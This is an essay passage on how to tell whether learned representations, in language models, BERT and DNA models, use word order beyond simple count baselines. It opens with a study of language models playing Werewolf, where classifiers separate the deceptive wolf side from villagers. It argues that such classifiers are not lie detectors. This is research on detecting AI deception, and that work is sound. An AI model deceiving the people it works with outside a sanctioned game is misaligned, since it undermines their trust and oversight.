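In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games that language models played in Chinese. A classifier using weighted counts of the characters in each statement distinguished the wolf side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy. Always choosing the larger side would have scored about 66%. BERT, which reads the characters in order, scored 84.4%, so its learned representation did not improve accuracy over the counts.

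The counts can identify roles without detecting any deception, so this classifier is not necessarily a lie detector. The same kind of classifier separated two groups on the good side, ordinary villagers and players with special powers, with 89.8% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. These players share a goal and differ mainly in what they know and have to talk about. For example, a player who can inspect others at night reports the results the next day.

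The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. Wolves still used slightly more words from both the certainty and uncertainty dictionaries. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but nearly all of that difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Nobody checked whether any statement was true, so even a perfect classifier, whatever representation it used, would have shown only that wolves and villagers talk differently.

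### What would count as evidence of learned structure

A learned representation should first improve on composition, and NTv3 does so on most of the DNA datasets. That gain need not come from order. The agent transformer improved on simpler summaries even though it couldn't detect order, and ESM2 kept part of its lead after a complete shuffle. Joining NTv3's embeddings to the counts again after the count-preserving shuffle would help show whether its gain depends on order. The counts would be identical before and after, so any gain that disappeared would have depended on the arrangement of the words. A different baseline, such as one that also recorded roughly where each word occurs, could still remove the gain.

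A model that reliably scores the working promoter above a non-working sequence with the same letters must be using their order. Success on one kind of minimal pair can still reflect a very narrow ability, since the hand-built promoter programs pass almost perfectly and can do nothing else with DNA. The pairs therefore need to cover several rules, with backgrounds and spacings that were absent from training. Failure is also ambiguous when the test compares likelihoods, because the model may represent the difference without assigning the working version a higher probability.

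Transfer to new data helps exclude rules that work only because of accidents in one dataset. The LSTM's lead on new question sets is evidence against such rules. But a shortcut can also transfer if the same accident occurs in both datasets. For example, counting words like "thrilling" would work on both film and book reviews. The order-free network also reached about 73% on new question sets, so transfer alone can't show that a model uses order. How far a model must transfer is also an open choice. The agent transformer worked on tasks and models it hadn't seen, but on new benchmarks it did no better than an untrained copy of itself.

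Predicting the next element tests sequential knowledge more directly than a global label does, as the behaviour episodes showed, where order helped to predict the next action but not the goal. It needs a baseline too. Six-letter word counts already contain a simple predictor of the next letter:

P(next letter | previous five) = count(six-letter word) / count(its first five letters followed by any letter).

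If ACGTA is followed by another letter 100 times, and that letter is C 30 times, a table of these counts predicts C with probability 0.3. A DNA model has to beat this table on new sequences before its predictions are evidence that it has learned patterns longer than a word. Even then, the improvement might come from the composition of the surrounding region, such as a high proportion of A and T, or from a copy of a sequence the model has memorised.

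Predictions are most informative when only the structure in question can improve them. For promoters, one could give a model the first motif and compare the probability it assigns to the second at distances of 17 and 25 letters, with backgrounds of the same composition. A model that has learned the spacing should give the second motif a higher probability at 17. Cheng and Zhang instead added up the log-probabilities of all 100 letters, so changes in the background could have hidden a small effect of this kind. Even a clear preference for the correct distance would not show whether a classifier built on the model uses the spacing when it assigns a label.
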